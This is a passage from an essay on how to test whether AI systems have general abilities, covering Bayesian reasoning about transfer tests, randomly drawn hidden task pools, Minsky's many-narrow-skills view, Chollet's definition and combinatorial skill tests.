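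Suppose a system has passed one test that no one has searched for shortcuts, so the probability that it has the ability is 0.29. It then takes a transfer test, which systems with the ability pass with probability 0.8 and systems using shortcuts pass with probability 0.1. A pass raises the probability that it has the ability to 0.76, and a fail lowers it to 0.08. Critics and enthusiasts who agree on these figures beforehand both risk a result that counts against their view.

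Epoch could have done this with its elliptic-curve problem by specifying that the useful new idea it hoped for should produce high ranks without the surface that Elkies used. Critics could still do the same for the Riemann proof by naming a family of functions to which Claude's idea should extend. Maier notes that the proof covers the zeta function and one family of related functions but not the broader families for which mathematicians expect the same pattern. If the idea is as general as it seems, it may extend to some of them.

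If critics name the tests publicly, developers can train for them. The critics could instead publish a large pool of possible tasks and draw a few at random once the developer has finished training. This would commit the critics to a standard without letting the developer know which tasks to concentrate on.

### When many narrow skills are enough

A more radical reply to the charge of narrowness is that general intelligence may be nothing more than a large number of narrow skills. Marvin Minsky took this view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He wrote of human intelligence that "the trick is that there is no trick", and thought it came from the great variety of our mental processes, not from any single principle. If he was right, showing that a system solves each task by a different narrow method does not prove that it lacks intelligence, because we might work the same way.

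This view has a lot in its favour for practical purposes. Someone who uses a system for law, accounts and travel plans has little reason to care whether its results come from one ability or three. The view also fits how language models improved, by getting somewhat better at many tasks at once.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which a mere collection of skills would lack. A fixed set of skills, however large, is useless for a task outside it. People often handle such tasks by combining skills they already have. For example, a cook who can also keep accounts can price a menu without special training.

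Combinations are also hard to prepare for. A thousand skills can form 499,500 pairs. If a developer has trained a system on 5,000 of them and testers draw 200 pairs at random, the training will have covered only about two of the pairs drawn. Suppose the system succeeds at each skill 90% of the time. It should then succeed at about 81% of tasks that need two skills in succession. If it scored far below that, the skills would not be combining well. A score near 81% would be hard to explain by practice on those pairs, even if nobody had searched the tasks for shortcuts.
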